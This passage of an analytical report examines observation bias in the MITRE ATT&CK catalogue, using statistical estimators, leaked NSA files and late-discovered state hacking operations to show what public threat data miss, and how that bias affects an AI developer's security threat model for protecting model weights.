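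When several security companies don't report a technique, their silence isn't always better evidence that it is rare than one company's silence would be. Suppose attackers use a technique often, and each of five companies has an 80% chance of noticing it. If those chances are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so their joint silence would be strong evidence that the technique is rare. But if all five rely on the same kind of sensor, and there is a 20% chance that this sensor cannot see the technique at all, then all five miss it 20% of the time, and their silence is no stronger evidence than one company's.

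Real companies lie between these extremes, but they share blind spots. Most depend on EDR, which doesn't cover firewalls or hypervisors, and they see little of what attackers do before reaching the victim. Cyentia found that its sources were weakest on Reconnaissance and Resource Development, the two tactics that cover an attacker's preparations.

Anthropic's data show how much the counts can change with the observer's viewpoint. In the study by Guru and colleagues, 69% of the accounts had used Claude for Develop Capabilities, a Resource Development technique that mostly meant writing malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network. Remote Services, one of the main ways of doing this, appeared in 31% of Mandiant's cases.

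Neither set of figures shows the true frequency of techniques. Anthropic sees only what people ask its model to do, and the study covers only accounts with enough detail to map to ATT&CK. But Anthropic could see preparations that are nearly invisible from a victim's network, so its data added much more than another company with the usual sensors would have.

### How many groups are missing

The fish-counting method, which earlier gave an estimate of the indicators that two vendors had missed, can do the same for groups. ATT&CK had 152 groups, Malpedia had 800, and 145 were in both, so the estimated total is

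152 × 800 / 145 ≈ 839

The two catalogues together list 807, so only about 32 would be missing from both.

This is far too low, because the two catalogues draw on the same public record and so are not independent. A group with a full page in ATT&CK has usually attracted attention, so Malpedia, which collects many more reports, probably has it too. A group outside ATT&CK may have had one obscure report or none.

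Let b be the chance that a group outside ATT&CK appears in Malpedia. Malpedia has 655 such groups, so there must be about 655/b of them altogether, and the total number of groups is

N = 152 + 655/b

The usual method sets b at 95.4%, the share of ATT&CK's own groups that Malpedia lists. The other two values in the table are invented.

| Chance b that a group outside ATT&CK is in Malpedia | Estimated total | Missing from both |
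|---|---|---|
| 95.4% | 839 | 32 |
| 50% | 1,462 | 655 |
| 10% | 6,702 | 5,895 |

The two catalogues would look the same in all three cases, so they can't be used to tell which case is true. Even the last row leaves out groups that never appear in any public report. For those groups, b is zero, and the data would be the same whether there were ten of them or a thousand.

Security companies' internal lists suggest that the first row is much too low. Google labels each new cluster of activity with "UNC", for "uncategorised", and a number, and the labels in Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* go up to at least UNC6602. If Google assigns the numbers in order, it has opened about 6,600 clusters. There are far fewer groups than clusters, because analysts may start a cluster from a single intrusion and later merge it with another, and they sometimes split one scheme in two. For example, UNC6040 tricked employees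 by phone and stole their companies' data, while UNC6240 is the label for the extortion demands that followed. But even if Google had missed no groups, there would have to be about eight clusters per group for the total to be only 839 groups.

Malware gives a better check, because Google publishes a total. ATT&CK had 794 pieces of software and Malpedia had 3,367, with 498 in common, so the same method puts the total at about 5,370. Google was tracking more than 6,000 malware families by the end of 2025, including 714 added that year, so it must have had about 5,300 at the end of 2024, shortly before Saha and colleagues copied Malpedia. The estimate of 5,370 is probably too low, because it would mean that one company knew of practically all the malware in the world.

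Companies define malware families differently, so the comparison is only approximate. One known error raises the estimated total, because ATT&CK counts ordinary programs such as Ping as software and Malpedia mostly doesn't, which reduces the overlap between them. Even with this error, the estimate looks too low.

The method also assumes that the population doesn't change during the count. Mandiant encountered 224 malware families in its 2025 investigations, and Google had begun tracking 126 of them that year. Some of those may have existed unnoticed for years, and others were new. Writing new malware is much easier than inventing a new technique, so the list of techniques should be closer to complete than the list of malware.

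### The next report and the next intrusion

A formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking estimates how often the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. If n observations include f₁ kinds that have appeared exactly once, the chance is about

f₁ / n

The reason is that if we remove one observation at random and then add it back, it will look new only if it was the only one of its kind. This is true of f₁ of the n observations, so the chance is f₁/n.

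In ATT&CK, an observation is a link between a group and a technique. The 152 groups had an average of 23.2 techniques each, or about 3,530 links in all, and 147 techniques were linked to just one group. The chance that the next link will be to a technique with no group so far is therefore 147/3,530, or about 4%. That chance is small even though nearly half the techniques in the catalogue had no group, perhaps because those techniques come up very rarely in reports that name a group.

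Even as a forecast about reports, 4% may be too low. Saha and colleagues found 248 unlinked techniques in Malpedia reports covering 204 groups. At a rate of 4%, finding that many new techniques would take about 6,000 links, or 29 for each group, which is more than ATT&CK's own average. A different set of reports therefore seems to yield more new techniques than the formula predicts, though the test is not conclusive because some of the codes may be out of date.

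The 4% is an estimate about what will come next from the same source, which consists of actions that somebody detected, published and mapped. The more serious mistake would be to read it as a forecast about intrusions, which would imply that a defender prepared for every technique with a known user could expect to recognise 96% of what the next intruder does.

For example, suppose a tenth of attackers' actions use methods that are 100 times less likely than the rest to pass those filters. The share of records showing ordinary actions is then proportional to 0.9, and the share showing the hidden methods to 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. Only about one record in 900 will show a hidden method, although one action in ten uses one. The formula could therefore describe the records perfectly and still give a defender no warning of these methods.

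The gap will be widest for the most capable states, which supply few of the links.

### A lower bound, and a test of it

The statistician Anne Chao devised a way to estimate the smallest number of kinds that a survey is likely to have missed. It uses the number seen exactly once, f₁, and the number seen exactly twice, f₂:

missed ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

The reasoning starts from the case in which every technique is equally likely to come up. If each has an expected number of appearances λ, and appearances are independent, the chances that it appears zero times, once or twice are

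e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and (λ²/2)e^(−λ)

If all techniques are equally likely to come up, the number missed is about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of techniques recorded exactly once and f₂ is the number recorded exactly twice. If some techniques are more likely to come up than others, the true number missed is larger, so the formula gives a minimum.

For ATT&CK's links, f₁ is 147, but Saha and colleagues do not give f₂. They report that 287 techniques were linked to between 2 and 37 groups, so f₂ is at most 287 and the bound is at least 38. A minimum of 38 adds no information, because ATT&CK itself already lists 388 techniques without a group.

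Cyentia's study provides both numbers and a way to check the estimate. Of the 193 techniques then in the catalogue, 11 appeared in only one of the 22 sources and 12 in exactly two. Chao's formula gives 11²/(2 × 12), or about 5 missed, but 70 of the catalogue's techniques appeared in none of the sources. Anyone who had only the 22 sources would have concluded that there were at least 128 techniques, and might well have thought the list was nearly complete.

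Attackers may not have been using all of those 70 at the time. However, the Sightings Ecosystem detected 173 techniques over a period that largely overlaps with Cyentia's, so attackers were probably using at least 40 of the 70, even allowing for changes to the catalogue and some false detections.

The result for sub-techniques is even further off. Three appeared in exactly one source and 15 in exactly two, which gives a bound of 0.3 missed sub-techniques, but the catalogue had 342 more. Only 13 of the 22 sources reported sub-techniques, and those 13 tended to report the same popular ones.

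Chao's formula gives a minimum, and a minimum of 5 is consistent with a true figure of 70, so the formula did not fail in either case. The estimate was so low because the sources resembled one another. A technique that most of them can detect soon appears in three or four reports and no longer counts toward f₁ or f₂, and a technique that none of them can detect never enters the calculation. The estimate would still have been 128 if the catalogue had contained a thousand more techniques that no source could detect.

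## What leaks and late discoveries show about the most capable states

Sometimes someone steals an intelligence agency's files and posts them online, or an investigator comes across an operation that began years earlier. Because this evidence did not come from the usual reporting, it allows a rough check on the public record. It can reveal what all the public sources missed, which comparing those sources with one another cannot do.

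### The NSA's list of other states' hackers

In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. A batch released in April 2017 contained a set of scripts named Territorial Dispute. NSA hackers ran these scripts on computers they had broken into, to check whether another state had already hacked them.

According to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries' Hackers* (2018), the files dated from 2013, when the NSA was tracking at least 45 state operations. An NSA team had started a list of suspects in 2007 and numbered each one as it was added, from SIG1 to SIG45. The team usually looked for two to five telltale traces of each suspect, such as a file name. Some matches came with an instruction to call for help or pull back, because a rival might steal the NSA's tools or carelessly attract investigators.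 An agency that pulls back in such cases is also less likely to be discovered itself.

CrySyS Lab, a research group at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, spent a year matching the traces to public reports and its own large malware collection. By March 2018 it had firmly identified only a handful of the 45, though it had plausible guesses about many others. SecurityWeek's *NSA Used Simple Tools to Detect Other State Actors on Hacked Devices* lists ten known groups and tools that the traces appear to match, including Russia's APT28 and Turla, France's Animal Farm, and Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment.

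The list has numbers instead of names, so nobody can say exactly how many of the 45 were publicly known. About half of SecurityWeek's ten, including Stuxnet, had appeared in public reports by the end of 2013. The main reports on the others followed in 2014 and 2015. So at least five were probably known when the NSA compiled the list, and at least ten when it leaked.

At least two of the 45 were still unknown in 2017, and researchers later used the leaked traces to find them. Kaspersky identified SIG27, and Sophos' *Shadow Broker leaked NSA files point to unknown APT group* reports another find. If each number stands for one actor, the public knew of between 10 and 43 of the 45 (22% to 96%) at the time of the leak. The top of that range is unlikely, because Packet Storm's *Kaspersky identifies mysterious APT mentioned in 2017 Shadow Brokers leak* says many were unknown to the industry.

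The NSA could be years ahead of companies even on groups that they eventually found. In 2011, the NSA may already have been tracking tools used by Dark Hotel, a group probably based in South Korea, about three years before the security industry exposed it. The NSA's list also has gaps, because the agency could add only operations it had noticed.

SIG27 is the most useful case for readers of ATT&CK because Kaspersky's *DarkUniverse* describes its methods. The group was active from 2009 to 2017, and Kaspersky found it in 2018 by following the leak. It sent its victims tailored emails with malicious Office documents, recorded their keystrokes, took screenshots and stole their email. These are familiar techniques, and ATT&CK has entries for all of them, yet the group stayed hidden for eight years. Its operators were careful to build a new copy of the malware for each email and open a new cloud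 storage account for each victim. Kaspersky found about 20 victims and believes there were many more.

### What leaked tools reveal

The April 2017 batch also contained DanderSpritz, a toolkit for use after a break-in. It belonged to the Equation Group, Kaspersky's name for a group widely linked to the NSA. Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group's Post-Exploitation Dashboard* lists persistence, reconnaissance, movement to other machines and antivirus evasion among its functions. The toolkit is much better engineered than most criminals' tools, but its functions fit ATT&CK's existing categories.

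Lechtik and Grossman (2019) recount Symantec's discovery that APT3, an allegedly Chinese group, had used variants of Equation tools before the leak. *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017) discusses how hackers who spy on and borrow from one another complicate attribution. States that do this can learn about their rivals' methods years before anyone publishes them, so several intelligence services can already know about a technique long before it is added to ATT&CK.

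A month before that batch, in March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of CIA documents about hacking tools. Symantec matched the documents to a group it called Longhorn, which it had been tracking since 2014 without publicly tying it to the CIA. The public mainly learned from the leak who was behind activity that Symantec had already seen.

Even a large Chinese security company seems to have had trouble identifying American operations in China. Its research arm, 360 Threat Intelligence Center (2019), reviewed 2018 and named seven publicly known groups that were still attacking Chinese targets, none of them generally regarded as American. It mentioned Vault 7, the Shadow Brokers files and Slingshot only as exposures by others that were thought to involve American intelligence. In March 2020 the company accused the CIA of having hacked Chinese organisations for 11 years,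 relying heavily on the Vault 7 leak to link the attacks to the agency. If the accusation is correct, investigators who had access to the victims and a strong motive to blame the United States still needed a leak to identify the attacker.

Leaks from Chinese contractors concern less skilled work. In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 internal documents from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked for China's police and intelligence services. The files included chats, product manuals and lists of victims, and analysts linked the company to several groups they already knew. American prosecutors later said i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Those prices suggest work well below a top-tier state operation. In November 2025 another leak, reportedly of more than 12,000 documents, exposed work by the Chinese security company Knownsec. Neither leak is good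 evidence of the capabilities Chinese intelligence reserves for its own staff.

### Five late discoveries

The operations in this table came to light through investigation, in most cases with a good deal of luck.

| Operation | Time active before exposure | How investigators found it | What ATT&CK records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation Group | About 14 years, from 2001 to February 2015 | Its malware was on a computer that several other states had also infected | A group with four techniques |
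| Stuxnet | About 5 years, counting from a version of 2005 | It spread far beyond its target | A piece of software |
| SolarWinds | About 15 months, from September 2019 to December 2020 | The intruders broke into a security company | A campaign, linked to Russia's APT29 |
| Operation Triangulation | About 4 years, from 2019 to June 2023 | The intruders infected a security company's phones | A campaign in the mobile section, with no group |
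| Volt Typhoon | At least 2 years, and probably more than 4, to May 2023 | Microsoft and government agencies investigated intrusions into American infrastructure | A group with 94 techniques and sub-techniques |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group* (2015) puts the group's victims at about 500 systems in at least 42 countries. Kaspersky came across the group's malware on a computer at a research institute in the Middle East. The Intercept reports that the same computer, which Kaspersky called the "Magnet of Threats", held tools that analysts link to Britain, Israel, France, Russia and a Spanish-speaking country. Investigators looking for one of these intruders could also find the others, and the NSA's list was meant to reduce that risk.

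Stuxnet became public in 2010 after it began spreading out of control. A former intelligence official told The Intercept that the NSA then added traces of Stuxnet to its list as part of a clean-up. The 2010 discovery missed an earlier "missing link" version, which Symantec identified almost three years later, according to Arthur (2013) in *Symantec discovers 2005 US computer virus attack on Iran nuclear plants*.

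In the SolarWinds operation, Russian foreign intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to network-management software. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the intruders went further into only a small fraction of them, including the security company FireEye. Government agencies and large technology companies had missed the operation for months when FireEye's staff noticed that someone had registered a new phone to an employee's account.

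Operation Triangulation infected iPhones through messages that the owner never had to open. It used four zero-days, one of which depended on an undocumented feature of Apple's chips. Kaspersky found it after noticing odd traffic from its own employees' phones, but did not say who was responsible. Russia's security service blamed the NSA, and Apple denied helping any government. ATT&CK therefore describes the methods without adding anything to a state's page.

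When the Five Eyes agencies exposed Volt Typhoon, iTnews' *Volt Typhoon attacks attributed to China* reported that Microsoft dated the group's activity to 2021. But in February 2024, American agencies said the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years, which means it was active by early 2019.

These delays limit how current ATT&CK can be. An operation that began in 2015 and stayed hidden as long as the Equation Group did would not become public until 2029.

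### A sabotage program from 2005

A driver called fast16 took even longer to discover. The NSA's leaked files listed software drivers that its hackers might find on a target's computer, with advice on how to react to each. For fast16, the advice was "Nothing to see here – carry on". Researchers could read that line from 2017, but nobody publicly explained it until SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), 21 years after the program was built.

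SentinelOne found that fast16 secretly changed the results of high-precision engineering calculations. It also spread to other computers on the network, so a second machine would probably produce the same wrong answer. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) reports Symantec's later finding that the program targeted simulations used to design nuclear weapons. SentinelOne regards it as the work of a state but does not name one. The NSA's note suggests that the agency knew whose program it was.

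Somebody had uploaded the main file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, nearly ten years earlier. Only one program flagged it, and with little confidence. Researchers therefore had access to the evidence long before anyone understood it. SentinelOne has since turned the analysis into a test for AI models, and capable models might let researchers re-examine other old files of this kind with little effort.

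fast16 is also direct evidence of an attacker shaping what defenders can see. Before spreading, it normally checked for 18 security products and stopped if it found one. The companies that made those products were therefore unlikely to learn about fast16 from their own customers, however good their detection was.

### Four techniques against ninety-four

MITRE's *Equation* (2017), the catalogue's page for the group, listed four techniques and sub-techniques in August 2026, two months before version 20:

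- Environmental Keying: malware that unlocks only on the intended computer.
- Hidden File System: storage that the operating system does not show.
- Peripheral Device Discovery: here, finding out which hard drives a computer has.
- Component Firmware: altering the code inside those drives.

Most of the four techniques on the group's page are unusual, and none covers everyday parts of an intrusion such as getting in, stealing passwords, moving between machines or taking data out. The page's introduction describes the group as a known user of zero-day exploits, but none of the techniques covers exploiting a flaw.

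MITRE's *Volt Typhoon* (2023) lists 94 techniques and sub-techniques in version 20, 13 of which come only from campaigns linked to the group. The other 81 are still about 20 times as many as Equation's, though Equation had been active for much longer when Kaspersky exposed it. This difference does not show that the Chinese group uses 20 times as many techniques.

The difference has a lot to do with who published reports on each group. For 43 of the 81 techniques, MITRE's only source on the group itself is a joint government advisory of February 2024. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's copy, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the advisory comes with tables mapping the group's activity to ATT&CK. MITRE's staff thus received a long list of techniques from agencies that had investigated several victims. No Western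 government has given them such a list for the Equation Group.

Secrecy only partly explains why Equation's list is short. MITRE's *Equation (G0020)* relies on two Kaspersky papers, one of which is mainly about Gauss, a different piece of malware. Malpedia lists later public work on the group's tools by Symantec, Trend Micro and others. Trend Micro's *Equation Group Takes Precise Calculations* mentions infected USB drives, discs handed out at events and tampered media sent by post, none of which appears on the group's page. MITRE refuses leaked documents, but it could probably lengthen the page using companies' published analyses. A short page can therefore mean that a state was hard to catch, that MITRE did not work through the available reports, or both.

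### The case that ordinary techniques are enough

Some specialists think these gaps matter less than they appear to, because even the best state hackers mostly use ordinary techniques. Their best-known source is Rob Joyce, who was running Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, when he gave a public talk in January 2016 on which security practices frustrate intruders most, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016).

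Engadget's *Zero-day exploits aren't as important to the NSA as you think* (2016) reports that he rejected the idea that states open every door with a "master skeleton key". The Register (2016) quotes him as saying that on large corporate networks, "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero day". Other ways in, such as unpatched known flaws, were easier and less risky.

In *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, Schneier lists Joyce's six phases of an intrusion: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, establishing persistence, installing tools, moving laterally, and collecting and removing data. These closely match ATT&CK's tactics. The NSA later published its own system for classifying attackers' behaviour, which NSA (2018) describes as a common technical vocabulary. The agency evidently thinks general categories are useful for describing other states' hackers.

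Volt Typhoon fits Joyce's description well. MITRE says the group relies mainly on valid credentials to keep its access. Of the 17 pieces of software on its page, 12 come with Windows, four are freely available tools, and only one is malware the attackers developed themselves. DarkUniverse supports the same view, and so does fast16, which spread through weak or default administrator passwords.

*Advanced Persistent Threats* (Saha, 2025), a thesis, found that most groups in ATT&CK and Malpedia have no distinctive pattern of behaviour. This adds some statistical support for the view that top-tier states do not work in a completely different way from everyone else, because if they did, their pages might stand out. The evidence is weak, however, because MITRE removes many distinctive details when it sorts behaviour into broad techniques.

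### The case that the missing part matters most

People who quote Joyce often leave out that he was talking about big corporate networks, where thousands of employees and forgotten servers offer many ways in. A small, isolated system with few users may leave an attacker no easy option. Joyce was also describing how often states use zero-days, not how much depends on them. Schneier thought the most important question was why the NSA had let Joyce speak. The agency has a duty to help American companies defend themselves, but it also benefits if its targets worry less about its rarest methods. Joyce's advice was sound whatever the agency's motive, and the leaks are broadly consistent with it.

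The late discoveries also include unusual methods. Equation altered the firmware of hard drives. The SolarWinds intruders reached their victims through a trusted supplier. Operation Triangulation depended on knowledge of Apple's chips that few people outside the company could have had. Even Volt Typhoon used zero-days to enter some networks, and MITRE reports that a separate team obtained access through internet-facing devices and passed it on.

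States can also combine hacking with human agents. Iran's enrichment plant was not connected to the internet, and journalists reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get Stuxnet inside. ATT&CK can record that malware arrived on a removable drive, but it covers little of how an intelligence service recruits the person who carries it, which may take years.

Both sides can be right about the same operation. Suppose an intrusion consists of 50 actions, of which one is a rare exploit that gives access to an otherwise secure system and the other 49 are ordinary. A defender needs to know about the exploit to keep the intruder out, even though it makes up only 2% of the actions, but can detect the intruder afterwards through any of the 49 ordinary ones.

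Those chances depend on how the attacker carries out each action. If the defender has an independent 5% chance of noticing each of the 49, the probability of noticing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^49 ≈ 92%

If a more careful attacker performed the same 49 techniques but left so few traces that the chance of noticing each one fell to 0.1%, the probability of noticing anything would drop to about 5%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a list of techniques cannot settle the dispute, since the two attackers' ATT&CK pages could be identical.

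### What kind of gap the cases reveal

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different errors as one. ATT&CK may be missing a technique, with no entry for some kind of behaviour. It may have the technique but be missing a procedure, the particular way a state carries it out. Or it may have both, but with links that give a false idea of how often attackers use them.

| Case | General technique | Missing procedure or detail |
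|---|---|---|
| Equation Group | Altering drive firmware had no public example from a real attack until 2015 | How the group did it, and on which drives |
| SolarWinds | ATT&CK covered attacks through suppliers, but had no entry for forging sign-in tokens | How the intruders altered the updates unnoticed |
| Operation Triangulation | Exploiting flaws in phones was a familiar technique | The four zero-days and the use of the chip's hidden feature |
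| DarkUniverse | Phishing, keylogging and theft of email were all familiar | The malware, and the separate accounts for each victim |
| fast16 | ATT&CK's entries for manipulating data already fitted it roughly | Which calculations it changed, and for what purpose |

The evidence is strongest for missing procedures, which appear in every row. Defenders had general names for most of what these attackers did, but those names would not have helped them find a particular file or recognise a tampered update.

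Missing techniques are rarer, but some of the cases include them. Researchers publicly demonstrated attacks on hard-drive firmware in 2013, and others described how to forge sign-in tokens in 2017, three years before the SolarWinds discovery. MITRE added an entry for forged tokens only after that discovery. A defender who followed published research could have known about both methods earlier than one who waited for proof of a real attack. Stuxnet exposed a larger gap, because until then the public had no confirmed case of malware that physically damaged industrial equipment.

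The cases show that the links can be badly wrong as a guide to frequency, but they don't show what the right numbers are. DanderSpritz proves that the Equation Group could move between machines, a behaviour its ATT&CK page does not mention. But a stolen toolkit shows only what its owner could use, not how often they used it. Joyce knew the true frequencies for one agency but gave no figures.

This evidence suggests that Joyce's side is mostly right about techniques. But its opponents are right that a state's procedures can determine whether anyone notices an operation, and that the few techniques missing from ATT&CK tend to appear in the most ambitious operations.

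### Accidents are a selected sample too

Operations that leak or go wrong may differ from those that stay secret. Two of the five late discoveries happened because the intruders attacked a security company, whose staff were unusually well qualified to detect them. Stuxnet was discovered because it spread too far, and the Equation Group because it broke into a computer that many rival groups had also broken into. A state that attacked one organisation without such expertise, using a tool that could not spread, would avoid these mistakes.

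The leaked files have their own bias toward older methods. The NSA's list was four years old when the Shadow Brokers published it, and fast16 was built for Windows 2000 and XP. Neither can show which methods states have developed since, such as ways to attack cloud services.

Researchers may also choose which old operations to expose, and some people doubt their motives. In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security company Antiy called SentinelOne's work a show of strength. SentinelOne says that its researchers were looking for the earliest sophisticated malware with the scripting language Lua built in, and that an unremarkable-looking file led them to the name on the NSA's list. Antiy is right to the extent that readers hear only about the discoveries somebody decides to publish.

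This selection could favour either side of the dispute. Investigators are drawn to extraordinary malware, so the famous cases may make states look more exotic than they usually are. But old malware collections and stolen toolkits can reveal only operations that used special tools. An intruder who logged in with a stolen password, used only the software already on the computer and had help from an employee may have left no file to find 20 years later.

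## Where the bias misleads an AI developer's threat model

A threat model is an organisation's account of who might attack it, what they would want and how they could get it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), its public framework for catastrophic risks, suggested ATT&CK as an aid to drawing one up. The May 2025 edition committed the company to working out how threats, sensitive assets and routes of attack are related, and gave ATT&CK as an example of how to do it. The same list of requirements pointed staff to RAND's guide on protecting model weights, so ATT&CK was never meant to be their only source.

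Anthropic (2026) calls the February 2026 version of its scaling policy a comprehensive rewrite. The edition that took effect on 8 July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does not mention ATT&CK. Anthropic's security staff may still use the catalogue. The company had come to think that lists of required controls for future models were too rigid, and it removed much other detail as well. It also covers the protection of weights in a separate framework, which it published to comply with a Californian law.

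Other developers have their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These developers need not plan for the same attackers as Anthropic. Anthropic is a useful example because it states whom its defences are meant to stop, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) also noted in an assessment of AI companies.

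### The attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic protects its more capable models under a standard called ASL-3. It has described the standard's scope in its policy and in the risk reports it publishes every few months. Anthropic set out the scope in February 2026, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarises the next report.

| Document | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded |
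|---|---|---|
| Policy, May 2025 | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and states using broad, untargeted techniques | States that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
| Risk report, February 2026 | Non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders | Sophisticated insiders, and states with capabilities such as new chains of zero-days |
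| Risk report, August 2026 | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders, and states with new chains of zero-days |

The exclusions have changed little, but Anthropic's reason for them has changed. In 2025 Anthropic expected tests to confirm that its model would not make the excluded attackers much more dangerous. By February 2026 it wrote that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In August, according to rud.is, it added that no frontier developer meets that standard. Anthropic cannot fully inspect its competitors' defences, so its statement is better evidence about its own security than about theirs.

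The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is broad, because Anthropic defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit these employees.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are more ambitious. Once AI can do the work of top research teams, Anthropic wants developers to show that even attackers backed by top-tier states could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly RAND's Security Level 4, which should stop most OC4 operations. That is one level below the level meant for OC5, the category for those states' top-priority operations.

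Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet these recommendations on its own. Its own plan is to fund "moonshot" research on security against the best-resourced attackers because, according to its safety roadmap, they may one day target it. It aims to harden its systems more widely by July 2027.

ATT&CK suits the attackers on Anthropic's 2025 list fairly well, because criminals and broad state campaigns leave many records. Employees are an exception, since Strom and colleagues write that ATT&CK focuses on external adversaries. A developer has more trouble when it builds a threat model for these attackers and then extends it to the states it had left out.

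### Reading coverage as protection

Security teams often chart their coverage by colouring in every ATT&CK technique they can detect or block. Even a fully coloured chart does not show whether they can stop techniques missing from ATT&CK. Before the SolarWinds discovery, a developer could have covered every technique in ATT&CK and still had no defence against forged sign-in tokens, which ATT&CK did not yet include.

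Strom and colleagues write that ATT&CK "is not intended to provide a checklist", and their examples show how little a coloured square can mean. Attackers run a Windows program called ipconfig to learn how a computer connects to its network. A company can record every use of ipconfig and consider the technique covered, but an attacker can get the same details from a PowerShell command. The technique Valid Accounts, which means logging in with real credentials, is even harder to cover. Employees log in all day, so a team that raised an alarm at every login would have too many to investigate. It may record logins and call that coverage, while another company uses the word only for techniques it can block.

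This is a central weakness for an AI developer, because the intruders behind BRICKSTORM and Volt Typhoon both relied on valid credentials, and a spy using a researcher's password may be hard to distinguish from the researcher.

Even good coverage of procedures protects much less against an attacker who can find the gaps. Suppose an intrusion takes six steps, with five possible procedures for each, and the developer's tools catch a random 80% of all procedures. These figures are invented. An attacker who chooses blindly completes all six steps undetected with a probability of

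0.2⁶ ≈ 0.006%

A state can buy many of the same security products and rehearse against them until it knows which procedures they miss. It then needs only one undetected procedure at each step, and the probability that it has one at all six is

(1 − 0.8⁵)⁶ ≈ 9%

The second attacker is about 1,400 times as likely to succeed against the same coverage. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a developer can write private detection rules that outsiders cannot test against. But the state can gain this advantage using only known techniques, by using ATT&CK itself to plan how to avoid particular defences, as Strom and colleagues suggest red teams do.

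### Ranking techniques by counts

A developer that cannot cover every technique may prioritize them by how many groups use each one, because the count seems objective. Version 15.1 of ATT&CK linked 79 groups to Malicious File, the top technique in the ranking by Saha and colleagues, and one to Hardware Additions, in which an attacker connects a device to the victim's computers or network. That group, DarkVishnya, was a criminal group that planted small computers inside banks in eastern Europe.

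If each link counts as one recorded use, and attackers used the two techniques equally often, a use of Malicious File would have to be 79 times as likely to leave a record as a use of Hardware Additions. If the gap were larger than that, Hardware Additions would be the more common technique.

So large a gap is unlikely. Anybody can email a harmful file to thousands of people, whereas planting a device requires someone at the building, so Malicious File is almost certainly more common. But a developer should care about expected harm, and a device inside the network that holds the weights could do far more damage than a bad attachment on an office laptop. Let b be the number of times likelier a use of Malicious File is to leave a record. Let h be the number of times greater the average harm from a use of Hardware Additions is, after allowing for failed attempts. Hardware Additions then deserves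 the higher rank if

b × h > 79

| How many times likelier Malicious File is to leave a record (b) | Harm ratio at which the order reverses (h) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79 |
| 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 79 | 1 |

The value of 8 is the gap between the criminals and the top-tier state in the invented example at the start. With that gap, the order reverses if a planted device does ten times the harm.

A count of one is also very imprecise. If records arrive independently, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. At the top of that range, the ratio falls from 79 to 14, and with b at 8 the device would need to do less than twice the harm.

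The order can reverse still more easily if the developer wants to know how many groups use each technique rather than how often they use it. Suppose every group that uses Malicious File does so 300 times, with a 1% chance of a record each time. About 95% of these groups will end up with a link, so 79 links imply about 83 groups. Now suppose that 83 groups also use Hardware Additions, but only four times each. If each use had about a 0.3% chance of being recorded, the expected number of links would be one. A technique about a third as likely to be recorded per use could therefore have as many users as the most widely shared entry in the catalogue and still be linked to only one group.

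### Testing against known groups

Companies also use ATT&CK to test their defences. Strom and colleagues distinguish between adversary emulation, in which testers imitate a particular group using what analysts know about it, and red teaming, in which testers pursue a goal without relying on such knowledge. Emulation is easier to repeat and score, but it can make a product look better than it is, because the product's makers can study the same reports as the testers.

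*Survivorship Bias in Threat Emulation*, a blog post by the security company BC Security, compares the bias in threat reports to a wartime mistake about bombers. Engineers who saw damage only on the planes that returned might armour the wrong places, because planes hit elsewhere had not come back. Threat reports omit the opposite group, because they describe the attackers who got caught and leave out those who escaped. BC Security argues that the attackers who escaped were probably doing something different, and that a defender who always practises against the same attack sequence learns to stop only that sequence.

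Two invented products show how this can affect what a developer buys.

| Invented figures | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of familiar procedures detected | 95% | 80% |
| Share of unfamiliar procedures detected | 10% | 50% |
| Detection when 5% of procedures are unfamiliar | 91% | 79% |
| Detection when half of procedures are unfamiliar | 53% | 65% |

A test that imitates known groups would rank Product A first, and a company worried about criminals should buy Product A. Product B is the better choice if more than 27% of an attacker's procedures are unfamiliar, but the test would not show whether the developer's likely attacker is above or below that point.

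The best-known public tests of this kind, MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, have lost most of their participants. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 30 companies took part in the enterprise test in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, after Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew. MITRE's Charles Clancy said the team makes the test harder each year and may have gone too far in 2025. He also said companies can improve their products while preparing for the test, which benefits their customers but makes the score a less reliable forecast of how a product will do against an unannounced attack.

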